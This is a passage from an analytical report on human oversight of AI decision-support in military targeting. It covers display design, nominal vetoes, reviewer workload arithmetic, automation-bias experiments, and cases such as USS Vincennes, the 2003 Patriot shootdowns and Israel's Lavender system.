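Li and Steyvers acknowledge that delayed or missing feedback would make learning harder, and that their participants could not make an independent judgment. The scores for right and wrong answers also overlapped unusually little, so someone who knew the pattern could have reached 97% accuracy. A vision model may give the same high score to right and wrong answers. Decoys could also produce something like reversed confidence, since a dummy launcher parked in the open may score higher than a real one under a net.

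A force can supply some of the missing feedback in training by having operators judge past detections of objects that someone later identified on the ground. The operators would need a new set of these detections each time the model changes.

### Explanations, separate sources and the operator's own view

Designers often add explanations to an AI's answers, hoping that people will spot bad reasoning. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the answer from the effect of the explanation. In the study, 27 master's students had to choose the missing panel of a visual pattern. They were right 37.0% of the time working alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, which was either a written rationale or a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced the model. Their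 confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation, even though the explanation did not make them more accurate.

The first experiment had only 27 students, but a second with 100 had similar results. Accuracy was between 53.5% and 60.5% with every kind of AI support, and adding explanations or probabilities did not improve it significantly over showing the answer alone.

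Explanations did help with logic questions from the US law-school admission test. Among 80 students, accuracy was 48.5% with the AI's answer alone and 72.5% when its written reasoning was included. Students who saw the reasoning also corrected more of the AI's errors, though still fewer than half (47.5%, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only the answer). The reasoning may have helped here because readers can check a written argument against a written question. To check the sentence "the object has a launch rail", an approver would need a picture that shows the rail. For a vision model, then, an enlarged frame is a better use of the space than a written explanation.

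Written reasons should help more when a language model has drafted the report, provided the approver can open the passages the reasons rely on. Two studies suggest caution about marking doubt in such text. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking, explanations of why the AI was uncertain worked no better than explanations of its verdict. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking the uncertainty of individual words made people agree with the AI more without helping them detect errors. In the same study, marking uncertain relations within an answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they treated the markings as a substitute for checking.

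Another option is to show what each source indicates instead of one combined verdict. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested this and counted how often people either followed correct advice or overrode incorrect advice. The rate was 61.8% with a combined verdict and 66.9% with separate verdicts and explanations. Both rates are below the 75% that a person would have scored by accepting everything, since the AI was right in 75% of trials. The separate verdicts and explanations made people follow the AI more often, but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. Separating the sources on a targeting screen is still useful because the approver can then see when two of them used the same video.

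The order of presentation may matter as much as the content. Cao and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which delaying the AI's suggestion reduced over-reliance. If the analyst studies the truck before seeing the AI's label, "launcher", the force gets at least one opinion that the label did not influence.

That opinion can also cause problems. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, organised quiz tournaments for 23 experienced players. Teams answered each bonus question, saw the answers of two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Teams with AI did better than the humans or the AIs did alone. But when a team's first answer was wrong and one AI agreed with it, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. When the humans and the AIs disagreed, the AIs' confidence scores were almost no help in telling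 who was right. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped teams give up wrong answers. Every team answered before seeing the AIs' answers, so the tournaments can't show whether this order works better than seeing the AIs' answers first.

Agreement had a similar effect in the skin-cancer experiment, where people whose first answer matched the AI's changed it in only 6 of 375 cases. The analyst and the model both see the truck from above, so the software should not count their agreement as a second source. The record should include what the analyst first judged, when, and on what evidence.

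Asking for a first judgment takes time, so it makes no sense when a missile is incoming. It suits the analyst better than the approver, who cannot study sixty unlabelled frames.

### The context a display should carry

Scores and explanations describe how a machine analyzed its data, but much of what could change an approver's mind is not in that data. The six kinds of context proposed here follow from the legal duties and the approver's four questions, but are not an official standard.

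The display should show the age and source of the data beside each item. A page that refreshes every second looks current even when its map of protected sites is five months old. The display should also list any conditions in the current operation that differ from the tests, such as haze or a new camera angle, because the approver can't act on a general warning that performance may vary.

The page should always have fields for contrary evidence and missing checks. If the contrary evidence field is blank, the approver can't tell whether someone looked and found nothing or nobody looked, so the analyst should have to state which. Each missing check should include an estimate of how long it would take, which the approver needs to judge whether the check is feasible.

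For nearby civilians and protected sites, the display should label default figures as such, give the time of the last observation, and mark anything that has changed since the last review. A lawyer who approves a strike at ten o'clock has assessed only the scene at that time, so if a van pulls up later, the green tick marking the approval should disappear until the lawyer has looked again.

In a crisis, the page should separate what the sensors detected from what a person or model infers from it. The officials in the simulated crisis run by Hughes and colleagues generally had more confidence in AI's ability to identify events than in its ability to determine causes. They were willing to use its output to start an investigation but not as the only basis for high-stakes action. If forty launchers leave a garrison, the commander should see the count on one line and "attack likely within twelve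 hours" on another, with the name of the person or model that made the inference.

### Two screens for the same truck

The details in both of these screens are invented.

| | Poor screen | Better screen |
|---|---|---|
| Object | "Launcher, 87%" | "Truck with long folded frame. Analyst: probably a launcher, could be a drilling rig." |
| Machine's record | Blank | "About 9 in 100 such flags were right. Tested in clear weather; haze today." |
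| Evidence for | One picture | "Video from above, 4 minutes old. Radio emissions from the area yesterday, not traced to this truck." |
| Evidence against | Blank | "Last month's picture shows pipes stacked by the barn." |
| Checks | Two green ticks | "Second review used the same video. Low-angle pass not done: 6 minutes." |
| Civilians and protected sites | "Low risk" | "House 40 metres away, not watched since 06:10. Figure of 4 people is a default. Clinic 600 metres away; site list 5 months old." |
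| Changes | Blank | "Van arrived at the house after the legal review." |
| Choices | "Approve" or "Refuse"; aircraft 9 minutes away | "Approve", "Refuse", "Order low-angle pass" or "Call analyst"; aircraft 9 minutes away |

Everything on the poor screen could be accurate, but the better one shows two things that the approver would otherwise have to think of unprompted. The first is the large gap between the machine's record, "9 in 100", and the analyst's "probably". The approver should ask what justified that gap. The analyst's grounds are an enlarged frame and radio emissions that nobody has tied to the truck.

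The other concerns timing. The low-angle pass takes six minutes and the aircraft needs nine, so the check that would probably settle the question need not delay the strike. The system might contain both numbers, but an approver who sees only one can't compare them.

### The risk of overload

The better screen takes longer to read, and adding information doesn't always improve a screen. In the nurse-scheduling study, which used eye-tracking glasses, adding short explanations to the AI's advice raised the share of time participants spent looking at the advice from about 19% to 24% and lowered the share spent on the schedule itself from 71% to 64%. They accepted about the same number of suggestions either way. On a targeting screen, a paragraph about the model could similarly draw the approver's eyes away from the picture of the truck.

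Technical detail can also make it harder for some people to take part in a decision. In the simulated crisis, the participants with technical expertise led the conversation, which excluded others from parts of it, and one official didn't feel confident enough to decide. Hughes and colleagues also warn that details about a tool may lead decision-makers to give it too much weight. They recommend a main assessment that anyone can follow, with technical information and an expert available on request.

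A layered targeting display needs a rule for what can go below the first page. Details that would rarely change the decision, such as the model's version number or the full calibration table, can go there. Any doubt about what the object is, and any missing check, has to stay on the first page, because an approver under pressure may never open the second.

Some designers would go further and show only warnings, leaving the page empty when nothing is wrong. This is quick to read, but it depends on the software recognising its own problems, and people may take the absence of a warning as reassurance. In the puzzle experiment, when expressions of doubt were placed according to the model's uncertainty, people accepted 62% of the wrong moves left unmarked, compared with 56% when there were no expressions of doubt. The difference hints at this effect but was too small to be conclusive. Still, a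 few short lines that always appear in the same place, including the ones that read "not checked", are probably safer than a page that stays empty until there is a warning.

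## Why the power to refuse may not give real oversight

A *nominal veto* is a formal power to refuse that the approver lacks the time, information, skill or freedom to use well. An approver who reads "Low-angle pass not done: 6 minutes" on the better screen has a good reason to hold the strike, and the "Refuse" button works. But the approver may still not press it, because dozens of other nominations are waiting or because the commander complained yesterday about delays. A better screen cannot remove these pressures.

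Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth assured a Senate committee in spring 2026 that "humans make decisions", Lyngaas reports. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio.

### What a working veto needs

To use a veto well, an approver needs time to check, information that doesn't come from the system under review, the skill to interpret it, the authority to act on the result, and no reason to fear refusing. This list combines two accounts. Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) proposes three tests of real control: whether the operator can explain the recommendation, whether there was time for a proper legal assessment, and whether a person remained free to reject the machine's advice. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*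 (2025) mostly concerns civilian systems but explains in more detail why people don't use a power they have.

A force can remove the time for review without changing any rule, by adding nominations or shortening the period before a recommended aircraft leaves the area.

Independent information is easier to lose without noticing. If the picture, the casualty estimate and the summary all come from one system, an approver can read every line carefully and still only be checking the system against itself. EDPS uses "quasi-automation" for decisions that people formally make but that a system's recommendations heavily influence. Where operators rely heavily on such recommendations, it advises organisations to presume that the system operates autonomously and to design the oversight accordingly. This presumption is useful for targeting because it makes the force show that the human step adds something.

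A competent overseer knows how the system fails, and expertise in the subject does not guarantee that knowledge. EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI's suggested grade beside each. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience. People may also defer to a complex system because they feel unqualified to question it.

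An approver may have the authority to refuse a target nomination but not to change what produced it. Suppose the model starts labelling every drilling rig in the district as a launcher. The approver can refuse each nomination, but may have no power to suspend the model or order another drone pass. Similarly, when Britain's exams regulator used an algorithm to set school grades in 2020, its external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied it.

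The last condition, freedom from penalty, can fail even if nobody threatens the approver. EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a system in case it later proves right. If the approver refuses the truck and a launcher fires from that farm an hour later, the log shows who refused. But the log may never show a mistake if the approver accepts and the truck was a drilling rig. An approver who cares about promotion therefore has a reason to accept doubtful nominations. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that deliberation also shrinks when a force comes to associate success with the speed and scale of its targeting. A unit that reports targets processed per day, for instance, will count every refusal as lost output.

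### Choices made before the approver sees anything

A veto also can't reverse some choices made before the approver sees the screen. If a threshold has removed some vehicles from view, refusing the remaining ones won't bring back the others. When the screen offers only one aircraft and one bomb, the approver is asked whether to attack that way, which is a narrower question than whether to attack at all. If the approver refuses because the bomb is too large, the software may propose the same truck with a smaller bomb, and nobody may ever ask what the truck is.

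Designers also have to choose what happens after a refusal. Suppose a refused nomination goes back into the queue for a different approver, with no note of the reason. If six approvers each independently have a 20% chance of accepting it, there is a 74% chance that at least one will, so the force will probably strike even though every approver has a veto. A refusal should therefore stay attached to the nomination, with its reason, until someone produces new evidence.

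Many people contribute to a target nomination, and each can reasonably believe that someone else makes the real decision. Small Wars Journal gives the example of a system that recommends attacking a hospital after mistaking it for a command centre. The commander, under time pressure, accepted a recommendation with a very high stated probability. The analyst had no access to the data behind it, and the programmer wrote the algorithm long before, with no knowledge of this operation. Each has a defence, but nobody judged whether the building was a hospital.

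This can change how people behave beforehand as well as whom others blame afterwards. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* argues that as responsibility spreads, people stop regarding the judgment as their own. Military ethicists describe a related habit, *moral buffering*, in which a person defers to a machine partly to avoid later guilt. The idea predates modern AI. A 1992 paper by Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn, discussed in The Conversation's *Human oversight of AI systems may not be as effective*, argued that working with computers can weaken people's sense of responsibility for the consequences.

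Adding reviewers is the usual remedy, but it works only if each one judges the case independently. If four people each catch half of all errors, and their misses are unrelated, together they catch about 94%. If each relaxes because three others are looking, and catches only a fifth, the four catch 59%. If the last three merely confirm what the first one found, the file still shows four signatures, but the group catches only 50%.

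### The workload

Even a conscientious team can run out of time. Suppose a system sends 1,000 nominations a day to six approvers, who each work ten hours. That daily total is in line with the published figures for Maven, but the other numbers are invented. The team has 3,600 minutes a day, or 3.6 minutes for each nomination.

If a proper check takes 20 minutes, the approvers can check 180 nominations. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 are wrong, and a proper check catches 80% of the errors it meets. A random selection of 180 would include about 18 wrong nominations, of which the approvers would catch about 14:

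> errors stopped = wrong nominations × share checked × share caught = 100 × 0.18 × 0.80 ≈ 14

If the six approvers pass every nomination they have no time to check, 86 wrong nominations go through. Without any review, 90% of the targets would have been correct, and a full day's work by the approvers raises that to about 91%.

The approvers let more errors through as the system produces more nominations. If it sends 2,000 with the same error rate, they still check 180 and stop about 14 errors, but the number of wrong nominations they approve rises from 86 to 186.

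The commander has several ways to respond. The comparison below assumes, generously, that a proper check never leads anyone to refuse a correct nomination.

| Policy for 1,000 nominations | Approvers | Wrong ones approved | Right ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check 180 at random, approve the rest | 6 | 86 | 900 |
| Check the 180 that look riskiest, approve the rest | 6 | 60 | 900 |
| Check all 1,000 | 34 | 20 | 900 |
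| Check 180 at random, hold the rest | 6 | 4 | 162 |

The second policy assumes that the staff can sort nominations well enough for half of the wrong ones to fall among the 180. They would need something better to sort by than the model's own score, which can be high even for its worst mistakes. The last policy is the only one under which approval means that someone has checked, but the force gives up most of its correct targets for the day.

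The approvers could instead spend 3.6 minutes on every nomination. This would stop more errors than 180 proper checks if a quick look caught more than about 14% of the errors, which is quite possible. But a quick look catches mistakes that are visible on the page, such as a clinic next to the aim point. It would rarely reveal that a supposed launcher is a drilling rig, because finding that out takes another drone pass or a telephone call. A force could sensibly combine the two approaches, with a quick look at every nomination and a rule that approvers must hold any they can't settle that way.

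War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* concludes that Western militaries cannot keep their present standard of human oversight while targeting at machine speed, and that they should redesign oversight rather than abandon it. The arithmetic supports the first conclusion. It also suggests that unless a redesign reduces the number of target nominations, it will need either many more reviewers or a much faster way to check each nomination properly.

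A high volume of nominations can also make approvers less likely to refuse lawful targets. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on such targets but doesn't require them, and forces have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they couldn't attack everything. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) contrasts a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with a system that produces 50 a day, which would be more than 18,000 a year. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany fear that this will erode restraint without anyone breaking the law. One remedy they discuss is to presume a strike unlawful if decision-support software assisted it and the civilian harm exceeds a fixed limit. The argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky leaves open whether bitter urban wars would be less destructive without such systems. But it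 identifies a use of the veto that error rates don't measure, which is to refuse a lawful strike that isn't worth making. An approver with 3.6 minutes has little chance to consider that question.

### The West Point experiment

The workload calculation assumes that approvers judge well whenever they have time. Many critics doubt this because of automation bias, which Kahn and colleagues tested for in an experiment on future officers at West Point.

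Of the 529 cadets invited in May 2025 from a compulsory course on international relations, 236 completed the survey in return for a little course credit. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify it. After answering, they saw advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer, except in a control condition with no advice. Participants were told that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. The advice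 was randomly right or wrong.

Besides the control, the study had eight kinds of advice, one for each combination of adviser, testing and correctness. Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using only the AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Answers changed after advice of any kind | 14% | 23% |
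| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after right AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The paper's headline figures for following wrong advice are 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public. These appear to be percentages of all easier rounds with AI advice, although the advice was wrong in only about half of them. The figures of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public are therefore closer to what most readers will want to know. They come from a statistical model that adjusts for knowledge of AI, attitudes to it, practice scores, age and sex. The cadets' rate is less than half the public's on either measure, but the 8.3% estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 4.4%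 to 12.1%.

Kahn and colleagues give figures of 44.4% and 45.1% for rejecting right advice, which they call algorithm aversion, and report no significant difference between the groups. But the totals, 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, are about what one would expect if they covered all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the participant already agreed with the AI. In that case, someone who gave the right answer, saw the AI confirm it and kept it would count as averse. So the figures can't show how often people rejected right advice that contradicted them, and they are poor support for the paper's conclusion that aversion was much more common than automation bias.

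The paper also gives two sets of rates for how often people changed their answers, and doesn't explain the difference. Its summary tables give 23% for the public and 14% for cadets, while the text gives 11.6% and 6.5%. For the text's figures, the researchers probably divided the count for each kind of adviser by all the rounds with advice, instead of only the rounds with that kind of adviser. That would explain why the text's rates for the public, 12.1% with AI advice and 11.1% with human advice, add up to the 23% in the table, when rates for two separate groups of rounds should average out to the overall rate. The cadets' figures fit less well, since 6.5% and 6.1% add up to 12.6% rather than 14%. Cadets switched less often than the public in both sets, but the tables give the better estimate of how often people switched.

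According to the paper's text, cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when they were told it had not. The public hardly distinguished between the two. The paper calls these conditions "high confidence" and "low confidence", which has caused confusion. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reported that cadets looked at the tool's own confidence indicators, but the tool had none, and participants saw only a sentence about testing.

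In the experiment, chance determined whether the advice was right, so that sentence had no connection with accuracy. Paying attention to it was still reasonable, and Kahn and colleagues treat doing so as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But a supplier could presumably influence the same cadets on a foggy day by writing "extensively tested" about trials in clear weather.

### What could explain the cadets' results

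The obvious explanation is West Point's teaching, which includes the responsible use of AI, but Kahn and colleagues accept that their experiment can't confirm this because they did not test anyone before and after training. Their measure of AI background, which combined knowledge, familiarity and experience, also showed no detectable link with following wrong advice once the model controlled for which group a person belonged to.

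Skill at the task may also explain the difference between the groups. The public got 52% of the practice rounds right, and guessing between two answers would give 50%. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have little reason to prefer their own answer to anyone else's. The difference remained in a statistical model that adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

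The three-year gap between the surveys also matters because ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the cadets had far more opportunity than the public group to see an AI make confident mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and that most people are still novices with AI. The first point is fair, but the experiment measured how people react to AI advice, and three years of chatbots could well have changed those reactions.

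Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", so the experiment's conclusions may not hold for serving officers.

The public group came from a larger study that is now mainly of historical interest. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in the nine countries using the same aircraft task. People changed their answers in 23% of rounds with advice. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least AI background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn took this as evidence that complete novices distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and the best informed come closest to the right level. That may be true, but the study's main measure counted every change of answer,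 whether the advice was good or bad, so it shows who relied on advice more but not whether they relied on it too much.

### Whether automation bias makes human review futile

Hehir (2026) argues in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that decision support systems make people prone to trust recommendations too much, and that errors become harder for people to detect as systems get faster. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* adds that tools that lighten mental work also encourage people to hand over judgment they should keep. If people always responded this way, human approval would be a formality even with a well-designed interface and few decisions waiting for review.

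Shereshevsky objects that legal and ethical scholars often assume automation bias, the tendency to defer to software, without military evidence, and overlook research on algorithm aversion. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross ran the experiments in *Black Box Warfare* (2026) using a close replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the 2,015 Israeli military personnel who took part were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the software, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

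This is the largest of the military studies and the closest to real targeting work. But comparing approval rates for human and machine sources shows which source people trusted more, not whether they trusted either or both too much. A lower approval rate also doesn't show that the refusals were correct.

In an Australian experiment, reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets short films of an unknown person approaching or passing friendly troops. The cadets controlled a remote gun with a mouse and had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some films carried labels like those a vision model produces, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions. The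 experiment gave no sign that people blindly follow such labels, though with only 81 participants it could have missed a modest effect.

So the military evidence doesn't support the claim that trained people accept whatever a machine recommends. Experts do sometimes follow bad advice, as the radiologists did, and even the cadets followed some of it. Automation bias seems to vary with the person and the task, so a force can try to reduce it.

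The West Point result also provides little evidence about an approver with a nominal veto, because the cadets had nearly everything that a working veto needs. They looked at the aircraft themselves and committed to an answer before they saw the advice. They had practised the task, they had a guide to check against, and nobody penalised them for disagreeing. The task was also small enough to do in the few seconds they had. An approver with sixty one-page summaries and an impatient commander may have none of these advantages.

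The advice in the experiment was also wrong about half the time, far more often than any force should accept. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varies. If so, the experiment may understate the problem with a system that is right 95% of the time, because its users will see few mistakes and may stop looking for them.

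*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita) examines users, technical design and organisations as sources of automation bias. Most of the experiments concern users. The six approvers in the workload example had no automation bias, but they still failed to catch 86 of the 100 wrong nominations. Selecting and training perfectly sceptical officers would not change that result if they were given the same queue.

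### Why reducing automation bias can produce algorithm aversion

Dobos and colleagues told their cadets that the labels might be wrong. The researchers suggest that this warning led some cadets to ignore the labels altogether, though people may also simply prefer what they can see for themselves.

Ignoring the labels may have led the cadets to shoot more people who posed no threat. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that in the clearer films from one series the cadets made the right decision about 93% of the time when the person carried a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the person carried a camera. They usually shot the person with the camera. Some of those films had correct labels, but these made no detectable difference. Giving the labels more weight would also have made the cadets more vulnerable to the wrong ones.

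A general warning makes people less willing to accept both good and bad recommendations. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right, and the approvers accept 95% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. After a warning about automation bias, they accept 80% of the right ones and 45% of the wrong ones. They now stop 35 more errors but also refuse 135 more correct recommendations. In terms of Li and Steyvers' learning model, the warning has lowered their baseline trust without making them more sensitive to differences between recommendations.

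That might be a good trade-off for attacks on fixed sites, which the force can revisit later, but it would be a bad one for a system that warns of incoming missiles. A measure of automation bias alone would show only the improvement, because it includes the 35 but not the 135.

Algorithm aversion is usually described, following Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), as people's tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them err. Training has to include the system's failures, but a course made up mostly of mistakes could teach operators to disregard a tool that is usually right. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) also lists causes that have little to do with accuracy, including moral qualms and the wish for agency and control. Evidence of a low error rate may not persuade someone who objects to a machine having any part in a killing.

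Penalties can also push approvers towards refusing. If a force investigates every mistaken strike but never a mistaken refusal, its approvers have a reason to refuse whenever they feel unsure, even when friendly troops are under fire. The force needs to protect approvers who refuse on reasonable grounds, and to examine refusals as well as approvals to check whether those grounds were reasonable.

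Explanations are a possible remedy, since more detailed information closed the gap between human and machine sources in the Israeli experiments. According to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluation. But a rise in approvals is an improvement only if most of the additional approvals are correct. An explanation that made every strike easier to approve would reduce aversion but recreate the original problem.

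Approvers need help telling good recommendations from bad ones, rather than a reason to trust all of them more or less. The precise descriptions in the puzzle experiment gave people that kind of help. For the truck, the equivalent is the specific warning about folded masts seen from above, which an approver can apply to a particular case, instead of "be careful, the AI makes mistakes."

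## Recorded cases of human approval going wrong

Real cases can show how approval fails when people are frightened, tired or working from a bad file, which experiments can't, but the evidence for these cases is uneven. Official inquiries published findings on an airliner that a US warship shot down in 1988 and on friendly aircraft that Patriot batteries destroyed in 2003. For Gaza, the only evidence is the accounts of unnamed officers, and the Israeli military denies much of what they say. The Pentagon has investigated two more recent strikes, in Iraq and Iran, but hasn't published a full account of either. Nobody stopped the attack in any of these cases, whereas in the best-known false nuclear alarms somebody doubted the warning in time.

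### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them. Aegis used no machine learning, but its operators were in much the same position as an approver today, because they had to identify an aircraft from a symbol and a few numbers on a screen.

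Aegis also recorded its data, so the Navy's investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could compare its measurements with the crew's reports. The data showed the aircraft climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian identification code, while the crew reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

The mistake began when an operator reported a military code that the crew associated with F-14s. The airliner never sent one. Fogarty's report suggests that the operator had left his equipment pointed at Bandar Abbas, the airfield the airliner had just left, and picked up the code from a military aircraft on the ground. Bandar Abbas served both civilian and military flights, and the crew had intelligence warning of F-14s there, so the code seemed to confirm what they already half expected.

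Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, while his ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats. The crew had sent repeated radio warnings and received no answer, although most went out on a military frequency that airliners do not monitor. An officer said that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers acknowledged the remark. Someone had checked the airline timetable and missed the flight, which was 27 minutes late. Rogers let the aircraft come closer than he had first intended before he fired.

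Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed. He attributed the false reports that the aircraft was descending to "stress, task fixation, and unconscious distortion of data", and concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably given what his crew told him. David Carlson, the captain of a nearby US frigate, later wrote that he had watched the same aircraft and judged it no threat, but nobody on the *Vincennes* asked for his opinion.

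The design of Aegis also played some part in the error, which the usual summary, that the machine was right and the people were wrong, leaves out. The large displays did not show altitude. Operators read it from a small numerical readout that did not show whether it was rising or falling, and Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended looking at that part of the design. Aegis had also changed the airliner's track number during the encounter and reused the old number for a US aircraft far away. In a 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Kristen Dotterway argued that someone who asked for the old number could have received a correct reading for the US aircraft, which was descending. This remains a hypothesis, but if it is true, the crew could have reported a wrong altitude in good faith even though every figure in the system was accurate.

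The inquiry was limited because the Navy was investigating itself. Crowe acknowledged in 1992 that the *Vincennes* was inside Iranian waters when it fired, which the published version had not disclosed. The ship's location is relevant to judging the deadline. Rogers had only three minutes and 40 seconds to deal with the aircraft, but his crew was short of attention partly because the ship had gone after the gunboats.

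### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

In the first weeks of the 2003 Iraq war, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets. On 23 March a missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April two missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing Lieutenant Nathan White.

In the Tornado case, the Patriot software wrongly classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as the battery's own. Britain's board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in May 2004, found that the classification rules were too broad because they described anti-radiation missiles in general and took no account of what Iraq was likely to have.

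The crew had about a minute to decide. They queried the Tornado's identification transponder and got no reply, probably because the equipment had lost power. Neither a missile nor a jet with a failed transponder would reply, so the value of the silence as a second piece of evidence depended on how often transponders failed. The battery was also working alone, because the communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the air traffic was still in transit. The crew believed that a missile was coming at them and fired.

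The British board found that Patriot crews were trained to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". It also judged that if this crew had waited, the Tornado's path would probably have changed enough for the software to reclassify it. The crew followed procedures that depended on the software's classification being correct.

In the Navy jet's case, US Central Command's investigation found that the system had mistaken the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. According to *Army of None* (2018), by former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, an officer who saw the false missile on the screen ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. The system was in auto-fire mode, so it launched at once. If this account is right, nobody decided to fire on the F/A-18, and a person changed a setting without realising that it was the only thing still preventing a launch.

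In January 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its Patriot review. The task force counted nine ballistic missile attacks and about 41,000 coalition sorties during the war's main phase, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. This is a large-scale example of the base-rate problem. If Patriot had misread one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have given about four false missile warnings alongside nine correct ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would have been wrong.

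The task force criticised the transponders, the poor links between air-defence units, and the largely automatic way of operating. It accepted that a heavy missile attack would require that much automation. But the 2003 war involved few missiles and many aircraft, and the task force wanted operators to have more oversight and control in such conditions.

The *Vincennes* and Tornado cases call for opposite corrections. Closer attention to the screen would probably have saved the airliner, because the screen showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian code. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would not have been helped by looking more closely, because their software had classified the aircraft as a missile. They needed a source outside the system, or permission to wait. A force that took only one lesson from 1988, to trust the data, would have trained its crews much as the Patriot crews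 were trained.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel has used at least two decision support systems to find targets in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures, while Lavender helps identify people. No independent investigator has published a study of either system, so the evidence here is less authoritative than Fogarty's tapes.

The best-known account is by Yuval Abraham, published in *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew site Local Call in April 2024. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that the Lavender system scored the people of Gaza by how closely they resembled known militants, and at one stage marked 37,000 as suspects. By their account, staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found about 90% correct, and the army then approved wide use of the lists about two weeks into the war. They said officers often checked little more than whether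 the target was a man, and commanders accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians to kill one junior fighter.

Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes an officer who said that he spent 20 seconds reviewing each target, did dozens a day, and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that rate, 60 targets would take 20 minutes. Unless he had a great deal of other work, something other than the number of targets kept his reviews short, such as an instruction or a belief that looking longer was pointless. His well-known account doesn't prove that the workload was impossible, though people often cite it as proof.

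The Israeli military disputes the central claim. In April 2024, it said that it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definition.

This disagreement is partly about words, since a database that ranks people by their likely links to an armed group is a decision support system whatever its owner calls it. The military's denial is also hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, which *The Guardian* reported after Abraham's article appeared. In it, an officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described using machine learning in 2021 to find new members of armed groups. He too insisted that people made the decisions.

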